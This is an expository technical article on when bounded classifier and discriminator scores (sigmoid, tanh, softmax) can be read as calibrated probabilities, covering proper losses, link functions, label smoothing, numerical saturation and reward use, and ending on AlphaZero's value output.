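# Whether bounded classifier and discriminator scores can be read as calibrated probabilities

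## The basic concepts of scores, probabilities and rewards

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or medical scans into those with and without a tumour. A binary classifier has two categories, conventionally called positive and negative. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers. The network outputs a number called a score, usually within a range such as 0 to 1, rather than a category. People often read this score as a probability. For example, if a spam filter gives an email 0.9, the user takes this to mean a 90% chance of spam. That reading is sometimes right, depending on how the developers trained the network and where they use it, but the score alone is not enough to tell.

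Developers train a network on examples that already have the correct category, called the label, attached. A formula called the loss assigns a penalty to each output, given the label, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until the average penalty is low. Given a new input, the trained network first computes a raw score, z, which can be any number, such as −7.3 or 41. A squashing function then maps z into a fixed range. Two common squashing functions are the sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1, and tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. With both, a higher z gives a higher output. Squashing guarantees that the output stays within the range, but it does not make the output a probability. For example, a sigmoid would also turn the outdoor temperature in degrees into a number between 0 and 1.

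To get a yes-or-no decision, the user picks a threshold and treats every input that scores at or above it as positive. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, describes the binary classifier this way and leaves open whether the score has been adjusted to represent a probability.

It can also be unclear whether a commercial product's scores are probabilities. OpenAI's moderation service screens text and images for harmful content and returns a value between 0 and 1 for each category, such as violence or harassment. The company's guide describes this value as the model's confidence that the input contains such content. A frame from a war film, for example, gets a violence score above 0.8. An earlier description, quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, also referred to confidence but included the sentence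 "The scores should not be interpreted as probabilities." In the current guide, OpenAI warns developers that the underlying model will keep changing and that rules based on particular score values may need recalibration. A rule that blocks everything above 0.8 can therefore start to block more or less than before.

A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell which of two sources an input came from. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) used one to train a second network, the generator, to produce realistic samples such as images. The discriminator learns to separate real training samples from the generator's output, while the generator learns to make samples that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. The paper describes the discriminator's output as the probability that a sample came from the real data. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*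 (2017), the discriminator is trained like any binary classifier with a sigmoid output, using label 1 for real samples and label 0 for generated ones. The tutorial adds that interpreting the output as this probability assumes that half of all inputs are real.

### Calibration, ranking ability and accuracy

The property that would justify reading a score as a probability is calibration. Write f(x) for the classifier's output on an input x, and y for the label, 1 if the case is positive and 0 if it is negative. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value v that it outputs,

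E[y | f(x) = v] = v.

The left-hand side is the average of y over all the cases that received the score v. Since y is always 1 or 0, this average is the fraction of those cases that are positive. *Probability calibration*, part of the manual for the widely used machine learning library scikit-learn, gives the example that about 80% of the samples with a score close to 0.8 should be positive.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, show why a forecast's exact value matters. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one means a loss of 0.9. Carrying it is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can apply that rule to it directly, even if a better forecaster exists. If the forecast is uncalibrated, the right threshold could be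 far from 10%.

Calibration is nevertheless easy to achieve and of little use by itself. A forecaster can be calibrated by always predicting the base rate, which is the share of positive cases in a population. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help distinguish one day from another. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) uses this case to argue that calibration is only a minimal requirement, and that between two calibrated forecasters, the one with sharper predictions is preferable.

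The base-rate forecaster lacks ranking ability, which is how well scores order positive cases above negative ones, regardless of their numerical values. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking gives 100% and a random one about 50%.

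*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) distinguishes the two properties with an example. Rain falls on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. A forecaster could also say 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. This sorts the days perfectly, but the numbers are wrong, because it always rains after a forecast of 75% and never after one of 25%. The table also gives the share of correct decisions for someone who expects rain whenever the forecast is 50% or more.

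| Forecast on rainy days / dry days | Calibrated? | Chance that a rainy day outranks a dry one | Correct decisions at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | yes | 100% | 100% |
| 50% / 50% | yes | 50% (counting ties as half) | 50% |
| 75% / 25% | no | 100% | 100% |

Anyone with the past record could correct the 75%/25% forecasts by replacing 75% with 100% and 25% with 0%. No relabelling could correct the forecaster who always says 50%, because those forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. The same reasoning applies to a neural network. As scikit-learn notes, a strictly increasing transformation of the scores preserves their ranking. Squashing functions are strictly increasing, so swapping one for another changes the scores but not their ranking. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so an excellent AUROC is no evidence that a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability.

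In everyday machine learning use, accuracy is the share of cases in which the thresholded decision is correct, so it depends on the threshold as well as on the scores. With a threshold of 80%, the 75%/25% forecaster never predicts rain and is right only half the time, though its ranking is still perfect. Accuracy also depends on the base rate. Sameni writes it as the base rate times the share of positives that the classifier catches, plus one minus the base rate times the share of negatives that it correctly clears. A classifier that catches 90% of positives and clears 70% of negatives is 80% accurate when half the cases are positive, but 72% accurate when a tenth are. If only one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate.

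*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses "accuracy" differently, to mean how close the predicted probability is to the true one. It similarly concludes that a predictor can be reasonably accurate without being calibrated, or calibrated but very inaccurate.

### A statement about a group

The definition of calibration averages over all cases with the same score, so a calibrated score describes a group of cases, and describes a single case only as a member of that group. Höltgen (2026) makes this point in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* by counting events. If forecasts are calibrated on a set of events, their sum is the number of those events that will occur. For example, if a hundred forecasts of 0.6 are calibrated, sixty of the events will occur, but the forecasts don't indicate which sixty.

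Höltgen gives the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. They were reporting the frequency of breast cancer in a group she belonged to, presumably women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who also grouped women by other features, such as age or family history, could have arrived at a different figure that was just as accurate for its own group. Gopalan and Hu make the same point about weather, where two calibrated forecasters can give the same day a 60% and a 30% chance of rain. Suppose one forecaster uses air pressure and the other uses the month. If it rains on 60% of low-pressure days and 30% of September days, they will give these two different forecasts for a low-pressure day in September.

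Whether an input has a single true probability is disputed. Höltgen holds that every probability depends on a chosen way of describing the situation, so even the odds of a fair die are not a plain fact about the die. Gopalan and Hu instead posit a ground truth, the exact chance of a positive label given everything in the input, which they treat as never directly observed. The practical consequence is the same whoever is right, because even if each input has one true probability, a calibrated classifier can be far from it on individual inputs, as long as the errors cancel within each group of equal scores.

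Those cancelling errors can be large. Suppose 1,000 patients all receive a risk score of 0.2 and 200 of them fall ill, so the score is calibrated. Suppose also that 100 of the patients share some feature of their medical history, and 60 of those 100 fall ill. Of the other 900, 140 fall ill, or about 16%. The score is too low by a factor of three for the smaller group, but a calibration check on the whole population would not detect this error. Gopalan and Hu give a similar example as a reason not to trust calibration alone. A claim that a score is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the population, and a hospital with a different mix of patients would need its own check.

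### Scores as rewards

A score can also serve as a training signal for another system. The usual framework for this is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions or, for a language model, its output. The return is the sum of the rewards over all steps, and training changes the policy to raise the expected return (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Many systems discount later rewards, multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

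The return is a sum of rewards, so it depends on their numerical values and not just their ranking. Without discounting, a behaviour that earns 0.6 on each of ten steps has a return of 6.0, while one that earns 0.9 on each of six steps has a return of 5.4. Squaring every reward keeps the rewards in the same order but changes the returns to 3.6 and 4.86, so the shorter behaviour now has the higher return.

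Rewards can be extrinsic or intrinsic, depending on their source. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an extrinsic reward as one that comes from the environment, outside the agent. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own model or from a model trained jointly with the agent. Murphy's standard example is a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, but a discriminator can also provide an intrinsic reward.

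Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Dodgeball*, trained humanoid robots in simulation to dodge flying objects. Some rewards were for the task itself, such as moving the body away from the projectile's predicted path. To make the movements look human as well, they took 90 motion clips of people dodging and trained four discriminators, one each for dodges to the left, right, front and back. Each discriminator learns to distinguish the joint movements in its clips from those the policy produces, and the policy earns more reward the closer the discriminator's output is to the target value for human movement. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *AMP* for animated characters, because nobody had a good formula for natural movement but there were plenty of examples. They call the result a style reward. It is intrinsic in the sense used here because a model trained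 alongside the policy computes it, although the human clips come from outside.

### When a score is a probability

Such a discriminator's output can be correctly read as the probability that a movement is natural only if three conditions hold. The same conditions apply to any similar reading.

A discriminator's score can be read as a probability only if the loss trains the network to output one. Peng and colleagues trained their discriminator to output 1 for movements from the clips and −1 for the character's own, penalizing the squared distance from the target. An output of 0.4 from that network cannot, as it stands, be read as a 40% chance. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes a discriminator for the same job that is trained as an ordinary binary classifier with labels 1 and 0, which gives at least some basis for reading its output as a probability.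 Both kinds of network are called discriminators, and both can supply a bounded reward.

The score must also refer to the event and the population the reader has in mind. A motion discriminator learns to detect whether a movement came from a particular set of clips or from a particular policy, in whatever proportion training mixed the two. That is different from detecting whether the movement is natural. A graceful dodge missing from the 90 clips could get a low score without the discriminator being wrong about where the dodge came from.

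Finally, the fitted model's outputs must match observed frequencies on the cases where people use it. Training with a proper loss, meaning one whose average is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, does not ensure this. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample in which each case is a single number x. Negative cases are spread evenly between −3 and 1, positive cases evenly between −1 and 3, and there are equally many of both, so the true chance of a positive is exactly one half anywhere between −1 and 1. Logistic regression, about the simplest classifier with a sigmoid at its end, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its output climbs steadily across this range and is badly miscalibrated. A constant output of 0.5 would have been perfectly calibrated. Using the score as a reward adds a further difficulty, because training then pushes the policy towards whatever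 inputs score highly, and the classifier's inputs may no longer come from the population on which the frequencies were checked.

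## What tanh and sigmoid do to a raw score

The sigmoid and tanh are the same curve on different scales. Their formulas are

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)),

where e is about 2.718. Dividing the top and bottom of the tanh fraction by e^z turns it into (1 − e^(−2z)) / (1 + e^(−2z)). Adding 1 then gives

1 + tanh(z) = 2 / (1 + e^(−2z)) = 2σ(2z),

so tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, and (1 + tanh(z))/2 = σ(2z). To get tanh from a sigmoid, one doubles the raw score, applies the sigmoid and stretches the result from (0, 1) to (−1, 1). The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, describes its tanh transformation as equivalent to these three steps.

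The doubling matters when someone reads the result as a probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If p = σ(z), the odds are e^z and the log-odds are z itself. A raw score that estimates log-odds in this way is called a logit. If instead p = (1 + tanh(z))/2, the log-odds are 2z, so the odds are e^(2z), the square of the odds that sigmoid gives for the same z.

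Take a network that computes z = ln 2, about 0.69, for some input. Then e^z is 2 and e^(−z) is 0.5, and three numbers are candidates for the probability:

- tanh(z) = (2 − 0.5)/(2 + 0.5) = 0.6
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67
- (1 + tanh(z))/2 = 0.8

If the sigmoid of a raw score gives odds of 2 to 1, the tanh of the same score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives odds of 4 to 1. The gap widens for higher scores. Where the sigmoid gives odds of 10 to 1, the rescaled tanh gives 100 to 1, so the implied chance of a negative drops from 1 in 11 to 1 in 101.

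Some binary classifiers have two raw outputs, a for the positive class and b for the negative, and convert them with softmax, e^a/(e^a + e^b). Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^a gives 1/(1 + e^(−(a−b))), which is σ(a − b), the sigmoid of the difference between the outputs. Outputs of ln 2 and 0 give 0.67, and so do outputs of 10 + ln 2 and 10, so neither output is a logit on its own.

### The range does not identify the probability

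Tanh turns a raw score of ln 2 into 0.6, and sigmoid turns it into about 0.67. Rescaling the tanh output to run from 0 to 1 gives 0.8. Suppose 300 inputs all get this raw score. The right probability is 0.6 if 180 of them are positive, about 0.67 if 200 are, and 0.8 if 240 are. If 150 are positive, none of the three values is right. The network's outputs are the same in all four cases, and all three values lie between 0 and 1, so checking the labels is necessary to tell which value, if any, is calibrated.

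Tanh is negative whenever z is, so its output can't be a probability for every input. Rescaling it to (0, 1) removes that obstacle but doesn't show that the new number is a probability. What the output means, if anything, depends first on the loss used in training. Some networks end in a tanh only to keep the output bounded. These include certain critics, which learn to separate two sources by a difference in score.

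A sigmoid output isn't necessarily a calibrated probability. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *A Distributional Representation Model For Collaborative Filtering*, built a network with a sigmoid last layer to predict how a user will rate a film. They describe the output as a probability, but they train the network by squared error against the ratings and suggest multiplying the output by 5 to get a score out of 5. An output of 0.8 is therefore a predicted rating of 4, not an 80% chance of some event.

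### What 0 and −1 mean on a tanh scale

If (1 + tanh(z))/2 is the probability p of the positive class, then tanh(z) equals 2p − 1, or p − (1 − p), which is the probability of the positive class minus that of the negative class. In the example, this is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. *Numerical Issues Affecting LDPC Error Floors* (Butler and Siegel, 2012) discusses the same scale for decoders, programs that recover transmitted bits from a noisy signal, and calls it the likelihood difference or "soft bit".

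If the network is calibrated, a tanh output of 0 means that the two classes are equally likely. Readers used to probabilities could easily misread it as meaning that a positive is impossible, which would be an output of −1. In exact arithmetic, tanh approaches −1 without reaching it. In a miscalibrated network, inputs with an output of 0 could be positive 20% of the time.

People also often drop the sign and call |tanh(z)| the network's confidence. This confidence is 0.6 for both z = ln 2 and z = −ln 2, although the probability of the positive class is 0.8 for the first input and 0.2 for the second. The chance that the predicted class is correct is (1 + |tanh(z)|)/2, which is 0.8 for both inputs, not 0.6. Someone who reads a confidence of 0.6 as "right 60% of the time" will expect 40 errors in 100 such cases and find about 20. A confidence of 0 means the prediction is right half the time.

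### Ranking survives, calibration does not

A strictly increasing function leaves AUROC unchanged because it preserves the order and ties in every pair of cases. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) proves this and contrasts AUROC with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the label (1 or 0), where lower is better. The Brier score depends on the forecast values themselves, so such a function can raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged.

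The table shows the results of applying several squashing functions to five invented inputs. Arctan is the inverse of the tangent function and ranges from −π/2 to π/2. Softsign is z/(1 + |z|). Hard clipping leaves z unchanged between −1 and 1 and replaces values outside that range with the nearer limit. All outputs are rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Function | z = −2 (negative) | z = 0 (negative) | z = ln 2 (positive) | z = 2 (negative) | z = 5 (positive) | AUROC | Brier score |
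|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.993 | 83% | 0.230 |
| Tanh | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.99995 | 83% | 0.251 |
| Arctan | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.937 | 83% | 0.219 |
| Softsign | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.917 | 83% | 0.213 |
| Hard clipping | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 75% | 0.255 |

The first four functions are strictly increasing and give the same AUROC. According to *Choosing a classification metric*, a tutorial from the machine learning company Probabl, a strictly increasing function changes only the part of the Brier score that reflects calibration, so those four rows differ only in calibration. Softsign has the best Brier score here mainly because it gives a less extreme value to the negative case at z = 2, which is no reason to prefer it. If that case had been positive, tanh would have had a better Brier score than softsign,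 0.058 against 0.080.

The functions differ most at the extremes. An output of 0.99 requires a raw score of 0.98 with hard clipping, 2.3 with the rescaled tanh, 4.6 with the sigmoid, about 32 with arctan and 49 with softsign. Read as a probability, each function's output implies a different rate at which positives become more common as z rises, and only labelled data can show which is close to the true rate.

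Yes-or-no decisions can change too. Probabl points out that decisions at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same if the transformation maps 0.5 to itself. All five functions in the table give 0.5 at z = 0, so they agree on every decision at that threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, however, the input with z = ln 2 counts as positive under tanh and hard clipping but negative under the other three.

Hard clipping also lowers the AUROC because it is not strictly increasing. It gives the negative case at z = 2 and the positive case at z = 5 the same score, so a correctly ordered pair becomes a tie, which counts as half a correct pair.

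A method that does more than relabel scores can also do well on probability quality but less well on ranking. Song and colleagues estimate, while a language model is still reasoning, whether its final answer will be correct. On problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the version of their method that used only a numerical score had a Brier score 0.18 lower than a moving average of that score (lower is better), but its AUROC, which measures ranking, was about 11 percentage points below that of the best simple method.

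### Saturation and vanishing gradients

A squashing function saturates when its input is so far from zero that changing the input barely changes the output. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) and that of tanh is 1 − tanh(z)². The chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains that both slopes peak at z = 0, at 0.25 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh, and approach 0 on both sides. The slope of tanh is 0.64 at z = ln 2 and about 0.0002 at z = 5.

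This affects training because networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each internal number changed slightly. Passing through the squashing function multiplies the gradient by the function's slope. Suppose a network with a tanh output should give −1 for some input, and its loss is the squared distance from that target. If z = 0, the output is off by 1 and the gradient with respect to z is 2. If z = 5, the error is almost twice as large, but the gradient is about 2,750 times smaller, so training can take a long time to correct it. The problem also depends on the loss, and the usual loss for sigmoid outputs cancels the small slope.

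### Rounding and the loss of the raw score

In exact arithmetic, saturation destroys no information. One can always recover the raw score with

z = ½ ln((1 + t)/(1 − t)), where t = tanh(z),

or, for a sigmoid output p, with z = ln(p/(1 − p)). For t = 0.6, the first formula gives ½ ln 4, which is ln 2 again.

The standard 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits, so the largest number it can hold below 1 is 1 − 2^(−24), and anything within 2^(−25) of 1 rounds to exactly 1. For a large raw score z, the distance between tanh(z) and 1 is close to 2e^(−2z). Setting this equal to 2^(−25) gives z = 13 ln 2, or about 9.01. Every raw score above that, whether 10 or 10,000, gets an output of exactly 1. Using 64-bit numbers raises the limit only to about 19.06, according to a general formula from Butler and Siegel.

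Software can reach the limit at a smaller input. Eigen, a linear algebra library, has a fast approximation of tanh that treats all inputs beyond 9 as 9. Another version of the code lowers this cutoff to 7.9 or 8.0, depending on the type of arithmetic, because Eigen's approximation is already exactly 1 there.

When t is exactly 1, the formula for z divides by zero. Programmers usually prevent this by clipping either z before the transformation or the output after it. PyTorch, for example, keeps the output of its sigmoid transformation slightly away from 0 and 1 so that it can be inverted. In 32-bit arithmetic, the highest raw score the inverse can return is about 15.9, so an original score of 40 comes back as about 15.9. The lowest is about −87, because 32-bit numbers are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1.

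The same asymmetry means the tanh–sigmoid identity can fail on a computer. At z = −10, tanh rounds to exactly −1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so (1 + tanh(z))/2 gives 0, but computing σ(2z) = σ(−20) directly gives about 0.000000002, from which one can still recover z.

Butler and Siegel report that published simulations of decoders, which combine many log-odds values, often seem to have capped the extreme values to avoid overflow. When they handled near-certain values properly, the error rate that remains even with a clear signal fell by several orders of magnitude for some codes.

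Many systems use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, and the rounding can disturb the ranking as well. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, tested models that score how relevant a document is to a search query. For one query, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, which uses a two-class softmax, gave at least five documents a score of exactly 1.0 in a 16-bit format. When they ran only the softmax in 32 bits, the top five scores ranged from 0.99948 to 0.99914, with no ties.

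Ties like these make an evaluation depend on the arbitrary order in which a program lists tied documents. On one standard measure of search quality, which runs from 0 to 100, the gap between the most and least favorable orders averaged 38 points for this model. Computing the final step in 32 bits reduced the gap to 1.2 points. In another comparison from the same experiments, the model beat a competitor 75.0 to 74.5 with 16-bit scores but lost 73.4 to 74.3 under the corrected procedure.

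When a sigmoid output is read as a probability, rounding it for display hides more about the odds as the score approaches 1. A score shown as 0.80 could be anything from 0.795 to 0.805, so the odds are between 3.9:1 and 4.1:1. For a score shown as 0.99, the odds could be anywhere from 66:1 to 199:1, and for one shown as 1.00 they have no upper limit. Anyone who may later need the log-odds should therefore store the raw score.

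## Which training losses make a score an estimate of probability

A squashing function fixes the range of a network's output, and the training loss determines which number in that range is best for a given input. Suppose 70% of the training cases that look like a certain input are positive. With some losses, the output with the lowest average loss converts exactly to 0.7. Other losses favor the highest output the network can produce, whether the share is 60%, 70% or 95%, so the share can't be recovered from the score.

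### Proper losses

Let p be the true probability that an input is positive, and q the network's prediction. If a loss assigns the penalty ℓ(1, q) when the case turns out positive and ℓ(0, q) when it turns out negative, the average penalty is

p·ℓ(1, q) + (1 − p)·ℓ(0, q).

Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, call a loss proper if, for every p, predicting q = p minimizes the average penalty. The loss is strictly proper if q = p is the only prediction that does.

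Squared loss has the penalties (1 − q)² and q². Their average simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only (q − p)² depends on q, and it is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else, so squared loss is strictly proper. Log loss, also called cross-entropy, has the penalties −ln q and −ln(1 − q). The slope of their average with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q < p and positive when q > p, so log loss is strictly proper too.

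Absolute error, unlike squared loss, is not proper. Its penalty is 1 − q for a positive example and q for a negative one, so for p = 0.7 the average loss is 0.7 − 0.4q. Predicting the true 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.42, while predicting 1 gives only 0.3. Counting mistakes at a threshold of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper. For p = 0.7, every prediction above 0.5 gives the same average loss of 0.3, so minimising this loss does not single out the true probability.

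*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) explains that a strictly proper loss reaches its lowest average over a whole population only when the predictions equal the true probabilities. That population is the one the training data represent, so a different mixture of cases changes the probability that the network learns. A loss that counts one class more heavily also changes it.

The true probability minimizes the average penalty under every strictly proper loss, but these losses penalize the same error differently. Reid and Williamson write the slope of the average penalty as (q − p)·w(q), where q is the prediction, p is the true probability, and the weight w is constant for squared loss and equals 1/(q(1 − q)) for log loss. Log loss therefore puts much more weight on errors near 0 and 1. For example, predicting 0.001 for an event with a probability of 0.01 adds the same amount to the squared loss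 as predicting 0.509 for an event with a probability of 0.5, since both errors are 0.009, but it adds almost 90 times as much to the log loss. This difference matters when a network can't be right everywhere and has to accept larger errors on some predictions to reduce errors on others.

### Links and composite losses

Proper losses need a prediction between 0 and 1, but the raw score can be any number. A link is a function ψ that turns a probability into a score, and its inverse turns a score v back into a probability. A composite loss applies a proper loss to that converted probability:

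ℓ(y, ψ⁻¹(v)).

The best-known example is logistic loss, which is log loss applied to σ(v). Its link is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so a raw score trained this way is a logit.

Combining logistic loss with the sigmoid also avoids saturation. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw score is σ(z) − 1 for a positive case and σ(z) for a negative one, which is the prediction minus the label. The sigmoid's slope, q(1 − q) with q = σ(z), cancels against the weight 1/(q(1 − q)). Walder and Nock (2020), in *All your loss are belong to Bayes*, note that every proper loss has one such matching link, apart from shifts and rescaling, called its canonical link.

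Tanh with squared loss is not a matching pair, so training can still stall when the tanh saturates. Log loss on (1 + tanh(z))/2 has a gradient of 2σ(2z) for a negative case, which rises from 1 at z = 0 to almost 2 at z = 5. The two losses have the same optimum, but log loss corrects a confident mistake much faster.

### The one consistent way to read a score

Many losses depend only on the margin, which is the label multiplied by the score. The label y is now 1 for a positive case and −1 for a negative one, so the margin yv is positive when the score has the right sign. A margin loss φ(yv) gives a positive case the penalty φ(v) and a negative case the penalty φ(−v), for an average of

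p·φ(v) + (1 − p)·φ(−v).

At the best score, the slope of this average with respect to v is zero. Writing φ′ for the slope of φ,

p·φ′(v) − (1 − p)·φ′(−v) = 0,

and solving for p gives

p = φ′(−v) / (φ′(−v) + φ′(v)).

This is Reid and Williamson's Corollary 14. They prove that a differentiable margin loss is a proper loss combined with a link if and only if the inverse of the link is this formula. Any other way of turning the score into a probability is inconsistent with the loss, except that several readings may be possible where φ is flat. The formula gives a different reading for each of three common losses:

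- Logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yv)), gives p = σ(v).
- Exponential loss, e^(−yv), gives p = e^v/(e^v + e^(−v)) = σ(2v), which equals (1 + tanh(v))/2. Boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers, often uses this loss.
- Squared loss, (y − v)², which equals (1 − yv)² for these labels, gives p = (1 + v)/2.

A raw score of ln 2, about 0.69, therefore corresponds to a probability of 0.67 after training with logistic loss, 0.80 after exponential loss and 0.85 after squared loss. The rescaled tanh correctly converts raw scores to probabilities for a network trained with exponential loss, even if that network contains no tanh.

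Squared loss on an unbounded score has a further problem, because (1 + v)/2 is a probability only for scores v between −1 and 1. Clipping the score afterwards is not always enough. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*, show this with three inputs, x = −1, 0 and 3, whose true probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 1. The line 2x − 1/3, clipped to between −1 and 1, gets all three right. But its unclipped value at x = 3 is 5.67, which squared loss penalises heavily because the target is 1. The line with the lowest loss has a slope of about 0.49, and after clipping it gives probabilities of 0.04, 0.28 and 1.

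### Losses on a tanh output

A tanh output s always lies within the range that squared loss requires. Its average squared loss is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)(1 + s)², with slope 2(s − (2p − 1)), so the loss is lowest at s = 2p − 1. Log loss on (1 + s)/2 has the same optimum. Setting the slope of its average, −p/(1 + s) + (1 − p)/(1 − s), to zero gives p(1 − s) = (1 − p)(1 + s), so s = 2p − 1. In both cases (1 + s)/2 estimates p.

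Logistic loss behaves differently if it treats s itself as a logit, which can happen when a programmer passes a tanh output to a loss function that expects a raw score. The best s would then be ln(p/(1 − p)), but s is limited to values between −1 and 1. The network can therefore express only probabilities between σ(−1) = 0.27 and σ(1) = 0.73. Exponential loss on s similarly limits the range to between σ(−2) = 0.12 and σ(2) = 0.88.

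Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), comes from support vector machines. On a tanh output, 1 − ys is never negative, so the loss equals 1 − ys. Absolute error, |y − s|, also equals 1 − ys here, and the linear loss −ys differs only by a constant. The average of 1 − ys is 1 − (2p − 1)s, a straight line in s, so it is lowest at s = 1 when p is above one half and at s = −1 when p is below it.

| Loss on the tanh output s | Best s | Best s at p = 0.7 | Best s at p = 0.9 | Correct reading | Probabilities it can express |
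|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2p − 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | (1 + s)/2 | 0 to 1 |
| Log loss on (1 + s)/2 | 2p − 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | (1 + s)/2 | 0 to 1 |
| Exponential | ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), limited to ±1 | 0.42 | 1 | σ(2s) | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| Logistic, with s as the logit | ln(p/(1 − p)), limited to ±1 | 0.85 | 1 | σ(s) | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| Hinge, absolute error or linear | 1 or −1 | 1 | 1 | none | only which class is likelier |

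Tanh never reaches 1, so when the loss is lowest at s = 1, training keeps pushing the raw score upwards. With logistic loss on s, inputs with true probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 all end up near s = 1. The correct reading, σ(s), gives about 0.73 for all three, which is too low, while rescaling s to (1 + s)/2 gives almost 1, which is too high.

Squashing functions preserve the ranking of raw scores, but some losses don't reward ranking inputs by their probability of being positive. At the optimum of hinge or linear loss, an input with a 51% chance of being positive gets the same score as one with a 99% chance. A network that stops training early will still give them different scores, but no formula converts a score of, for example, 0.6 into a probability. Mey and Loog reach the same conclusion for hinge loss on unbounded scores, where a score strictly between −1 and 1 is optimal only if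 the probability of a positive is exactly one half. Some critics use a linear loss, which is one reason not to read their outputs as probabilities.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the training targets but not the loss function. The usual targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With smoothing, each of K classes gets ε/K, and the correct class gets a further 1 − ε. *probly* (2026), which compares methods for estimating uncertainty, uses ε = 0.1, so with two classes the targets are 0.95 and 0.05.

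Under log loss or squared loss, the best prediction is the average target,

q = (1 − ε)p + ε/2.

Label smoothing trains a network to output q = (1 − ε)p + ε/2 when the true probability is p, which is s = (1 − ε)(2p − 1) on the tanh scale. This pulls predictions towards one half. With ε = 0.1, an input whose true probability is 0.99 gets 0.941, and one that is certain to be positive gets 0.95. A network that fits the smoothed targets perfectly is miscalibrated, because 99% of the cases it scores at 0.941 are positive. Anyone who knows ε can recover p by computing (q − ε/2)/(1 − ε).

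Developers use label smoothing because real networks often don't reach the optimum and are overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) describes it as making a model less confident on all samples. Whether this improves calibration depends on how large the reduction in confidence is relative to the overconfidence. According to *Regularization of ML models for Earth systems by using longer model timesteps* (2025), some amounts of smoothing make calibration worse. The same paper notes that researchers have used smoothing to train discriminators. A reader who doesn't know the training targets could easily mistake such a discriminator's score of 0.95 for a sign of residual doubt.

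*probly* also tests label relaxation, which gives zero loss to any prediction that assigns the wrong classes a total of at most α. With α = 0.1, every prediction from 0.9 to 1 gets zero loss on an input that is certain to be positive, so the loss is not strictly proper.

### Expected outcomes in games with draws

Squared loss estimates a probability only because the average of a 0-or-1 label is a probability. For an outcome r that can take any numerical values, the average of (r − v)² is

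(v − E[r])² + Var(r),

where E[r] is the average outcome and Var(r), its variance, doesn't depend on the prediction. The best output is therefore the average outcome, whatever the outcomes are.

Chess makes the difference visible. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained to play chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, has a tanh output called the value. Training reduces the squared difference between this value and the result of the game, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the value is accordingly an estimate of the expected outcome. In terms of the three probabilities, this is

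v = P(win) − P(loss).

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, rescaling gives

(1 + v)/2 = P(win) + ½P(draw).

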